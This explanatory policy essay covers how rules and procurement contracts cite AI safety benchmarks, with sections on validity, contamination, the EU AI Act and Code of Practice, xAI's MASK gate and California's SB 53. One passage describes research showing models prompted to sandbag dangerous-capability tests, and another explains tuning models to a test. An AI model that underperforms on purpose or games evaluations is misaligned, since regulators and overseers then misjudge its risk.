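# Naming AI safety benchmarks in regulation and government procurement: how a cited test becomes entrenched, and how to require evaluation without fixing one

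## What it means for a rule to rely on a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a scoring method, that researchers and developers use to compare AI models. A safety benchmark is meant to measure harmful outputs, dangerous capabilities or unsafe behaviour. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and public authorities have begun to use these scores too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes benchmarks as playing a growing part in regulation. A named benchmark is one that a rule, standard, contract or binding company policy identifies by title. Few binding rules yet name an AI safety benchmark, so the evidence on the consequences comes partly from expert argument and partly from older regulated fields, such as food safety and medical testing.

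### One duty, worded three ways

Suppose a ministry wants public-facing chatbots to refuse requests for dangerous help. Its drafter could put the duty on the provider, the company that offers the chatbot, in any of these forms:

- The provider shall ensure that the model scores at least 90% on benchmark X.
- The provider shall ensure that the model gives unsafe answers to no more than 2% of requests for dangerous help.
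- The provider shall assess the risk of unsafe answers, take steps to reduce it, and document both.

The clause about benchmark X is a prescriptive requirement, a rule that specifies exactly which method or test to use. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives a simpler example, an order to install a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme. An inspector can quickly check compliance with either rule. The required 90% is a result, so the provider can build the model however it likes, but it has no choice in how that result is measured.

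The 2% ceiling is a performance-based requirement, which states the result to achieve and leaves the method open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance-based regulation* likewise defines the approach by its focus on measurable outcomes, as opposed to set processes and techniques. Such a rule still needs a measurement, so somebody has to decide what counts as unsafe, which requests to sample and how many. If the drafter does not settle these points, the supervising authority or the provider will, quite possibly by using benchmark X.

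The duty to assess and document is a management-based requirement, which means a firm must plan, carry out and record its own risk assessment. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, developed the idea from case studies in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, where facilities differ too much for one set of instructions. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make the same argument for AI. They think an AI-assisted car brake can reasonably be held to the standard test for brakes, but they expect performance tests to work less well for general models because their uses vary widely. As evidence for this approach, they cite lower toxic air pollution in US states with prevention-planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning became compulsory. Nobody has yet shown similar results for AI.

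In practice, drafters mix the types. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* notes that pure versions are rare, and that goals often come with non-binding guidelines or "safe harbours", courses of action that the authority agrees to accept as compliance. Benchmark X could therefore be removed from the duty but still be named in the guidance. Coglianese and Crum also allow narrow instructions within a management-based regime. They suggest that where a risk is well specified, as when a user asks a chatbot how to commit self-harm, a rule might prescribe the response, such as information about a crisis line.

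### How a safety benchmark produces a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. For benchmark X, the phenomenon might be "refuses to help a user harm someone else". The task is a list of prompts, one of which could read: "My father keeps phoning the bank. Which tablets can I put in his tea so that he sleeps all afternoon?"

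The benchmark's designers write a rubric, a set of marking instructions. An answer scores 1 if it declines to help with the drugging and suggests a safe course, such as talking to the father's doctor, and 0 if it names a medicine or a dose. A grader then applies the rubric to the model's answer. For large tests the grader is often a second language model, called an "LLM judge". Some answers fall between the two marks. For example, a model might refuse but warn that certain common allergy tablets make older people drowsy. The rubric has to cover such cases, and two reasonable rubrics may score them differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check an LLM judge against human marks on a representative sample.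 The guidance mainly concerns capability tests and excludes refusal tests, but a refusal test with an automated grader needs the same check.

The metric turns the marks into one number. A model that earns 450 marks on benchmark X's 500 prompts scores 90% and passes. If the prompts are treated as a random sample of dangerous requests, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so a model that scores 89% and fails may be no worse than one that scores 91%. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

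How the evaluator counts answers matters just as much. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators often run each prompt several times. If a model answers every prompt safely 98% of the time, with each attempt independent of the others, its expected score averaged over ten attempts per prompt is 98%. If a prompt counts as passed only when all ten answers are safe, the expected score is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. The model passes the ministry's rule only under the first method. Results also depend on how much reasoning effort the evaluator allows, which company hosts the model, and whether the provider's safeguards are switched on. A rule that cites benchmark X by title alone leaves all of these choices open.

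### Ways in which a score stops informing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. Eriksson and colleagues describe a medical model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images but had learned to spot the chest drains doctors insert to treat the condition. Construct validity is harder to establish for safety tests, because people disagree about how to define the property being tested. Among the papers in Bean and colleagues' review that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition; the review gives "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% of all the papers reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

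Evidence of a benchmark's validity comes in several kinds, so simply calling it valid or invalid is too crude. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes whether the tasks cover the relevant domain, whether scores relate as expected to scores on similar tests, and whether scores predict behaviour after deployment. A test can give the same score every time and still miss part of what it should cover, or measure something else as well. Eriksson and colleagues cite research in which scores on many popular safety benchmarks rose with general capability, so a better score may reflect a more capable model without any gain in safety.

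Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the prompt about the tea has circulated online with its marking notes, a high score may show little more than memorization. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, regularly solved easy problems added to a programming-contest website before 5 September 2021 but none added later.

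One defence is a hidden test set, whose items the evaluator withholds from developers so that they cannot tune models to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted this approach in an evaluation programme that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, begins with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. However, outsiders cannot inspect hidden items, and inspection is one of the better ways to judge construct validity. Another defence is a rotating test, whose keeper replaces the items on a schedule while keeping the property measured and the pass standard the same.

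A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) lists saturation among the reasons for caution. How much it matters depends on how the rule uses the score. If a public buyer ranks bids by their scores on a 500-prompt benchmark and every bidder scores between 98% and 99%, at most five prompts separate first place from last. A pass mark of 90% can stay useful for longer, because it may still catch an unusually poor model.

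### What a legal citation adds

Goodhart's law holds that once people have a reason to raise a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure. A score is an optimisation target when developers work to change it directly, rather than by improving the underlying property. Benchmarks became optimisation targets without legislators' involvement. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single reasoning benchmark, and note that recipes for scoring well circulate online.

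When a rule cites a test, the score gains legal or financial consequences. A low score may keep a product off the market, lose a contract or expose the provider to a penalty. A rule can also give developers a reason to score low, if a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities brings extra duties. Deliberate underperformance on a test, by a developer or a model, is called sandbagging. In 2024, researchers whose work Eriksson and colleagues summarise prompted leading models to do worse on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general scores. The experiment showed that sandbagging was feasible, but not that any company had used it on a regulator.

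A benchmark is also harder to replace once a rule cites it. Researchers can drop a benchmark that is no longer useful whenever they like, but an authority may have to consult, amend the text and give firms time to adapt. Official use ends with deprecation, a formal decision that the benchmark, or part of it, should no longer be used. Until then, the benchmark may be entrenched, which means it stays in use because rules, contracts and past decisions depend on it, whether or not it still measures well.

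How strong the consequence is and how slow the procedure is depend on the kind of document that cites the benchmark. A code of practice details how firms can meet a broader legal duty. Signing one is usually voluntary, as with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, and gives firms a recognised way to show that they comply.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain that such standards are voluntary, but that providers who follow them gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers who don't follow the standard must show in another way that they comply. They would therefore have a legal incentive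 to use a benchmark included in such a standard, even though the standard is voluntary. The benchmark could also be slow to change, particularly where the law uses a dated reference, which cites one specific edition and does not update automatically when a later one is published.

A benchmark's effect in a government tender depends on where the tender cites it. The technical specification sets out what every bid must meet, so a requirement of 90% on benchmark X excludes a model that scores 89%. The buyer then ranks the remaining bids on the award criteria. If these give marks for higher scores on benchmark X, bidders have a reason to raise their scores well past any minimum. Once bidding has opened, the buyer generally cannot make a major change to the specification or the criteria without restarting the competition.

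### Why name a test at all

Despite these risks, a drafter has sound reasons to write "benchmark X". The most obvious is that an official can compare providers' results when every provider faces the same prompts, rubric and grader. Under a duty to assess and document, ten providers may submit conscientious reports that nobody can rank. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that the scoring of answers should always be comparable, even where evaluators adapt their prompts to get the best performance from each model.

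When a rule names a test, firms also know in advance what will satisfy the authority. Pouget and Zuhdi describe the Commission's specifications for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. These set the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople administer the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds to exceed, which leaves little ambiguity and gives the makers legal certainty. Pouget and Zuhdi add that unclear duties under the EU's data protection law fell disproportionately on small and medium-sized firms. The comparison with medicine is limited, because a laboratory can establish whether a blood sample contains HIV, while the answer about the allergy tablets is unsafe only under a particular rubric.

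Cost is another reason to name a test. Automated benchmarks are fairly cheap and quick to run, and developers already use them throughout development. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance of January 2026, suggests that they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. A town council with no AI specialists could ask bidders for a score on benchmark X but would struggle to judge a two-hundred-page risk assessment.

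Finally, naming a test gives providers less room to choose flattering evidence. Small changes in the wording or format of prompts can change a result considerably, and a provider that picks its own benchmark can try several and report the most favorable result. Outsiders often cannot check these results. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, only four of which supplied scripts to replicate the results. A rule can prevent most of this selection by fixing both the test and how it is run, but it loses much of that benefit if it names the benchmark and lets the provider choose the number of attempts and the grader.

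## Finding where rules and contracts already rely on particular tests

A useful record of each document includes whether it identifies a test by title and what a provider gains or loses by its score. Searching for benchmark titles finds only the first. A document can name a test without attaching any consequence to the score, or name none and still give every developer a reason to run whichever tests its competitors run.

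### A scale of reliance

Six kinds of consequence cover most cases. They run roughly from weak to strong, and the imaginary refusal test, benchmark X, can illustrate each of them:

- Illustration: the text mentions benchmark X as one way to test a model, and a provider can ignore it.
- Reporting duty: the provider must run benchmark X and disclose the result, but any score will do.
- Award criterion: a public buyer gives a bid more marks for a higher score.
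- Ground for exemption: a provider with the right score escapes some other duty, such as an outside evaluation.
- Presumption of conformity: if the model passes, the authority assumes that it meets the legal requirement the test covers.
- Pass/fail gate: if the model fails, the provider may not release it, or the buyer must reject the bid.

The order is approximate, since an award criterion in a very large contract may influence a developer more than an exemption from a minor report. Laws that add duties once a score passes a threshold belong with the exemptions, because a provider that stays below the threshold avoids those duties.

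A clause's place on the scale depends on what happens to a provider that never runs the test and to one that runs it and does badly. A different document may set those consequences. Suppose a ministry publishes guidance that recommends testing chatbots for unsafe answers, "for example with benchmark X". Here the benchmark is only an illustration. Later, the ministry's purchasing office writes a model contract that requires every bid to include results from the tests in the guidance. A bidder without a score now cannot compete, even though the guidance has not changed. Anyone looking for reliance on a test therefore has to follow such cross-references, including those in contract templates and internal purchasing rules.

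### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, refers to benchmarks in several places and names none of them.

Article 15 covers the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Its second paragraph requires the Commission to work with bodies that specialise in measurement to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but places no duty on providers. The third paragraph requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use, but leaves the choice of metric to them.

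Article 51(1) of the Act determines which general-purpose models are classed as having "systemic risk", which gives their providers heavier duties. A model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of parameters, the computing power used in training and its number of users. The Act names no particular benchmark here and instead uses training compute as a proxy, presuming high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. If it did name a benchmark, a low score could keep a model out of the class, and the test would then have the same effect as an exemption.

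Providers of systemic-risk models must then evaluate them under Article 55(1)(a), using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The word "standardised" suggests a common test, but the Act does not specify whose standard applies.

A named benchmark could still enter EU law in two ways. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, which fills in details without new legislation, and European experts have proposed a basket of benchmarks for this purpose. A harmonised standard could also include a test, which would then carry a presumption of conformity. Either could happen without a change to the Act, so a drafter should check delegated acts and published standards before concluding that EU law names no test.

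### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to relying on particular tests. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025 and has confirmed is adequate for its purpose. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what providers of models with systemic risk commit to when they sign. Signing gives providers less legal protection than a harmonised standard would, because the chapter expressly states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

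The chapter names no specific benchmark. It mentions benchmarks only as an example of a way to evaluate a model, along with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It is more specific about protecting a model from theft, naming a network authentication standard and a minimum strength of encryption, but signatories may use other measures that achieve the same purpose.

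Reliance on test scores comes in through Appendix 2, which lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The older model, called the safe reference model, must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about its design and behaviour, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

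1. The developer has looked for risks and does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. On relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which must be at least state of the art, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
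3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has grown.

Suppose a developer released model A last year after a full assessment and now wants to release model B, a cheaper version. It compares the two on three quick tests of biological knowledge. B scores lower than A on two and the same on the third. If the other conditions hold, B counts as similarly safe for biological risk. The developer must make a separate case for each of the other systemic risks it has identified, which always include cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

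The status exempts the developer from several duties. For the risk in question, the developer no longer needs independent external evaluators before release, as Appendix 3.5 would otherwise require, or has to give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release under Measure 3.5. If the status covers every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer need not update its report every six months for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Measure 10.2 also exempts it from publishing a summary of the report. The report itself is still compulsory and must explain how the model meets the conditions for the status.

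This makes exemption under the second condition depend partly on scores from benchmarks that the developer chooses. The condition also rewards low scores, so it makes sense only for tests of dangerous capabilities. On benchmark X, where a high score means that the model refuses dangerous requests, "lower than or equal" would favour the less safe model. Because *all* the scores have to stay at or below the old ones, every extra test is another chance to lose the exemption. If two models are equally capable and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of five independent tests, the new model has only a 1 in 32 chance of staying at or below the old one on all five. The margin of error is meant to absorb such chance differences, but a developer would still have a reason to keep its list short.

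The safest tests for a developer to put on the list are those other developers already use. The AI Office would find it hard to call a customary test irrelevant, while a developer that invents its own would have to defend it. A few familiar benchmarks could therefore acquire legal weight without being named in any rule. This is an inference from the incentives in the text, and there is no enforcement record yet to test it against. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers begin only on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

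The practice may also be hard to observe, because a developer that successfully claims the exemption for a model does not have to publish the summary of its report. Outsiders may never learn which benchmarks supported the claim. Other authorities could realistically copy this arrangement, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape what other countries expect of AI developers. An authority that does so could at least require developers to disclose the tests and the scores.

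### Company policies that name a test

Developers have also written tests into their own safety policies, often called frontier AI frameworks, which set out how a company will assess severe risks and when it will hold back a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. One of them, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made releasing a model conditional on its score on a public benchmark.

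The benchmark was MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. The evaluator puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, the model might act as a carmaker's spokesperson, told to protect the firm's reputation, and a customer might ask about a well-known recall. In a separate conversation, the evaluator asks the same question neutrally to find out what the model believes. If the model holds a consistent belief and its answer under pressure contradicts that belief, that answer counts as a lie.

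xAI's first framework, which it published in 2025, required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK before deployment. Critics thought this a poor safeguard. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. The limit was also generous, since a model that lied in 49% of the test situations would have met it.

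A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced the release of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that failed MASK with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to a longer version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company did not directly acknowledge a breach. It argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. These may be sensible reasons to treat a coding model differently, but the framework made MASK a pass/fail gate with no exception for coding models, and xAI overrode it.

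xAI (2025) kept the limit when it updated the framework on 30 December. The new version had a second gate, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions, measured with an internal test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also named four public benchmarks of dangerous capabilities: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench. For these it set no limit, and it reserved the right to revise the list.

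The results that followed show why it matters whether a named test has a threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27% on MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4 and well within the limit. The model answered 54% of VCT questions correctly, against a human baseline of 22%, and complied with 30% of requests on AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks such as fraud. The framework set no numerical limit for VCT or AgentHarm. xAI responded to the biology and chemistry results with filters on users' questions, and said it would explore further measures against malicious tasks.

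The card also shows that a test's name can identify it only loosely. The framework referred simply to MASK, but xAI used a modified version. The company could deploy Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several cooperating agents, but it measured only the single-agent mode because the test's instructions interfered with those of the individual agents. The card has no result for BioLP-bench, one of the four benchmarks in the December list.

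xAI has since dropped MASK from the policy. The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 names no benchmark and sets no numerical threshold (xAI, 2026). The company has replaced the gate with general promises to use "a set of benchmarks" for loss-of-control risks, to review risk tiers with a safety margin, and to reach an overall judgement based on all the evidence.

xAI still reports results on the test, but in an altered form. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, gives dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6 on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, since a model that plays a villain in a story deceives nobody. However, the 1.90% for Grok 4.6 can't be compared with the 27% for Grok 4.20, because the two figures don't show how much of the drop comes from more honest models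 and how much from more lenient marking. If xAI had kept a 50% limit and applied it to the new version, both recent models would have passed by more than 48 percentage points.

A company can remove a test from its own policy whenever it likes, so the test need not become entrenched, but outsiders cannot count on it to stay.

### How a self-chosen test becomes enforceable

xAI's framework was a voluntary promise when the company released Grok Code Fast 1. California changed the legal status of such promises on 29 September 2025, when it enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies most heavily to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above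 $500 million in the preceding year.

Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses those thresholds. If the developer fails to comply with its framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that writes "we will not deploy a model that scores above 60% on benchmark Y" could therefore make that limit legally enforceable, even though the law doesn't name the benchmark.

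How firmly the company binds itself depends on its wording. xAI's December framework, which claims compliance with the California law, at one point described MASK as an example of a benchmark that the company "may use", which commits it to nothing. A few paragraphs later, the framework made a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 the company's criterion for deployment, which reads as a commitment. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Because xAI's document also covered other risks, a defendant could argue that a test of honesty under pressure falls outside the part that the law governs.

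The developer can also change the rule. Under AGORA's copy of the law, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. A self-chosen gate is therefore much less durable than a test in a statute.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to avoid precise thresholds. The Attorney General can check whether a company has kept to a threshold, but a promise to exercise judgement is hard to breach, so a company that takes legal advice may well prefer the promise. xAI's removal of MASK from its policy fits that pattern, but it also fits other explanations, including the weakness of the test and the company's move to the vocabulary of the EU Code, from which the June framework takes its four main risk areas.

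The Code (Samwald et al.) creates a similar chain in Europe. It requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger that a model might reach, in terms of the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached so far. Signatories commit to going ahead with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable under their own criteria. The Code doesn't require them to define tiers by benchmark scores, but a score is an obvious way to make a tier measurable. If a developer uses one, the benchmark it chose becomes part of its conditions for going ahead, and the AI Office can hold it to them. A developer that changes its framework must explain how and why in a changelog.

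Here too, a search of public documents can miss a cited test that governs a company's decisions. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted framework, but they may publish a summary with sensitive material removed, and in some cases need not publish one.

### Guidance and unofficial mappings

Government guidance is usually at the weak end of the scale. For instance, Singapore's starter kit for testing applications built on language models is voluntary, so any test it recommends would be an illustration until a contract or a regulator made it compulsory. China's rules instead require providers to build their own banks of test questions.

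Private organisations sometimes name specific tests where the authorities have not. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a framework that translates the AI Act's broad principles into technical requirements and maps these to 27 benchmarks. This fills a gap, because the Act does not specify which tests developers should run. But the mapping is one group's interpretation and has no legal force, so good scores do not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

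The risk is that a hurried buyer, such as a city that wants an "AI Act compliant" chatbot, might ask bidders for their COMPL-AI results and award marks for them. The 27 benchmarks would then change from an illustration into an award criterion without the consultation that normally precedes a standard. Before citing such a mapping, a buyer should check which legal duty each test is supposed to represent and whether that duty applies to the product.

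### The instruments compared

Binding citations are very rare. None of the public rules discussed here names an AI safety benchmark. The only document that made a named benchmark a condition for release was xAI's company policy, which has since dropped it. No AI example turned up for two of the rungs, award criterion and presumption of conformity. The nearest parallel to presumption of conformity is in medicine, where Pouget and Zuhdi describe the Commission's specifications for diagnostic tests.

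| Instrument | Names a test? | Strength of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(2) | No | None; it asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks |
| AI Act, Article 51(1) and Annex XIII | No | Comparable to a ground for exemption, if low results keep a model out of the systemic-risk class |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(a) | No | Duty to evaluate, with the test left open |
| EU Code, list of evaluation methods | No | Illustration |
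| EU Code, Appendix 2.2 | No, only "light-weight benchmarks" | Ground for exemption |
| EU Code, risk tiers | No, the developer chooses | Pass/fail gate, if the developer defines a tier by a score |
| California's SB 53 | No, the developer chooses | Makes a gate in the developer's own framework enforceable |
| xAI framework, December 2025 | Yes: MASK, VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench, Cybench | Pass/fail gate for MASK; no threshold for the others |
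| xAI framework, June 2026 | No | General promise to use benchmarks |
| COMPL-AI | Yes, 27 benchmarks | Illustration, without legal force |

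## How a citation fixes a test and turns it into a target

None of the public rules discussed so far names an AI safety benchmark, so nobody has yet seen one become entrenched through law. The likely sequence starts when a rule cites one edition of a test. Firms build their compliance work around that edition, and tuning models to it becomes the easiest way to pass. Rival tests lose users and funding. By the time the test is no longer useful, replacing it would call past approvals and comparisons into question, so the firms that passed resist the change. AI research and older regulated tests support parts of this sequence, but the full sequence is still an inference.

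### One edition becomes the law

US federal agencies often make an outside document binding without reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The regulation that governs the practice, 1 CFR Part 51, limits it to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved. Later revisions have no legal effect until the agency amends its rule. This limit prevents a private body from changing the law without public notice by revising its standard.

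Suppose an agency cites version 1 of benchmark X, the imaginary refusal test. A year later, the benchmark's maintainers find faulty marking instructions for 30 of the 500 prompts and publish a corrected version 2. Providers must still pass version 1, faults included, unless the law gives the agency a quick way to update the citation.

Harmonised standards in the EU work in a similar way. The Commission publishes a standard's number and year in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity applies to that edition. A revised edition carries the same presumption only after the Commission publishes its reference, often with a transition period in which providers can use either edition. Standards bodies also use undated references, which point to the latest edition. An undated reference to benchmark X would make corrections apply at once, but it would also let the benchmark's keepers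 change providers' legal duties, for example by writing harder prompts.

An edition of an AI benchmark is harder to preserve than a printed standard because somebody has to keep the grader running. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test of hateful and toxic language. Its scoring relies on Perspective API, an online service that is due to close. A rule that cited this version would soon require providers to run a test that no longer works.

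Meanwhile, providers invest in the edition they have. Their engineers write software that runs the 500 prompts on every new model, their lawyers build a report template around the score, and their customers copy the 90% pass mark into contracts. These are sensible steps, but a provider that switched to a better test would have to redo much of this work and would get no legal credit for switching.

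### Why tuning becomes the cheapest way to pass

Suppose a model scores 70 on benchmark X and needs 90. The developer can do general safety work, such as training the model to recognise a harmful purpose however the user words the request, which takes 5 units of effort per point. It can also tune the model to the test, such as by training it on prompts in the same style, which takes 1 unit per point. General work would take 100 units and tuning would take 20, so the developer has an incentive to tune.

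If tuning raises only the test score, the tuned model passes with 90 but is no safer in use than it was at 70. A competitor that improves its model's safety more generally spends 80 units more to pass the same test.

The authority could withhold the prompts from developers. Tuning may still help, because a developer can often guess the style and format of a hidden test. If half of the gain carries over to the hidden prompts, each point takes 2 units, so tuning takes 40 units against 100 for general work. General work takes fewer units only when less than a fifth of the gain carries over. A fifth or more might still carry over if the hidden test consists of new prompts of a familiar type.

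Another option is to compare the test score with the model's behaviour among real users and penalise the difference. If the two figures start equal, general work raises both, and tuning raises only the test score, then the penalty for each point of difference must exceed the 4 units per point that the developer saves by tuning.

| Arrangement | General work | Tuning | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
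| Public test, no field check | 100 | 20 | Tuning |
| Hidden test, half of the tuning gain carries over | 100 | 40 | Tuning |
| Hidden test, a tenth of the gain carries over | 100 | 200 | General work |
| Penalty of 3 units per point of difference | 100 | 80 | Tuning |
| Penalty of 5 units per point of difference | 100 | 120 | General work |

The penalty figures assume that the authority checks every model. If it checks one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 40 units per point to have the same expected effect. The authority will also need some tolerance, since field results differ for innocent reasons. For example, one provider's users may ask for dangerous help more often than another's. But providers can use that tolerance for tuning. If the authority ignores differences of up to 5 points, the plan that uses the fewest units is to tune for 5 points and do general work for the other 15, for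 a total of 80 units.

A provider that is penalized for every failure it reports in field data has a reason to find fewer, so the authority would need evidence that the provider does not control.

### Rival tests fade and successful firms resist change

Benchmarks can come to dominate AI research even when no law cites them. A review by Eriksson and colleagues cites a study of 3,765 benchmarks, of which only a small minority became widely used. It is hard for new tests to displace well-cited ones, and researchers are under pressure to report results on the dominant tests even where a more specific one would suit their work better. A benchmark may become dominant by accident, because its creators released it alongside a model that became popular. It can also stay in use despite criticism. The review gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which developers continued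 to use after years of criticism.

A legal citation would add a financial reason for these habits. A developer with a limited budget pays first for the test that the law requires, which leaves less for the others. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that private producers already invest too little in keeping benchmarks valid, because much of the benefit goes to regulators, buyers and the public. The organization that maintains a cited test would have guaranteed users whether or not it made that investment, and its rivals would have less income to build a better one.

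Replacing the test then leads to a dispute about past decisions. Suppose 40 models have passed version 1 of benchmark X, and 15 of them would fail a better test. If the authority lets those 15 stay on the market, newcomers face a stricter rule than established firms. If it removes them, companies that obeyed the law can no longer sell their products. Even the providers of the other 25 models have to pay for another round of testing, and buyers can no longer compare old results with new ones.

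Esposito and Zhang model part of this resistance formally. In their model, a firm can put effort into influencing which items a benchmark includes and how much each one counts. The firm gains more from that effort when the stakes attached to the score are higher and when the design process is more open to private influence. They also list the timing of an item's retirement as something that can shape the result. By the same logic, firms that do well on a cited test have a reason to keep it in place after it has stopped measuring well.

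### The gap between laboratory and road

European car emissions are a well-measured case of a legally cited test whose results diverged from real-world emissions. In 2009 the EU set binding targets for the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, with penalties for manufacturers that exceeded them. The official figures came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), part of a series by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, notes that the cycle was not originally designed to measure average fuel consumption or emissions. Manufacturers could exploit some of its features to get artificially low results, though the report says it does not mean to incriminate them.

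*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official figures with fuel data from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The data came from 15 sources, including drivers' own records, company fuel cards and road tests by car magazines. On average, new cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. The size of the gap varied by source, but it grew in all of them.

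Much of the growth came from how manufacturers carried out the test. The rollers have to imitate air and tyre resistance, and manufacturers submitted the settings themselves. Independent organisations measured higher resistance than these settings reflected. One study that Tietge and colleagues cite attributes more than a third of the gap to the settings, and another attributes more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure. New technology accounts for a smaller part. Air conditioning, for example, uses fuel on the road but stays off during the test. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which fits the view that engineers were optimising for the test.

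The test still had some value. Official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while estimated road emissions fell by 10%. In the yearly figures, which rest on German drivers' records, the official average fell by 16 grams and the road estimate by 4 between 2001 and 2008, before the law, compared with 35 and 15 grams between 2008 and 2017. Road emissions therefore fell faster under the binding targets, although by less than half as much as official emissions.

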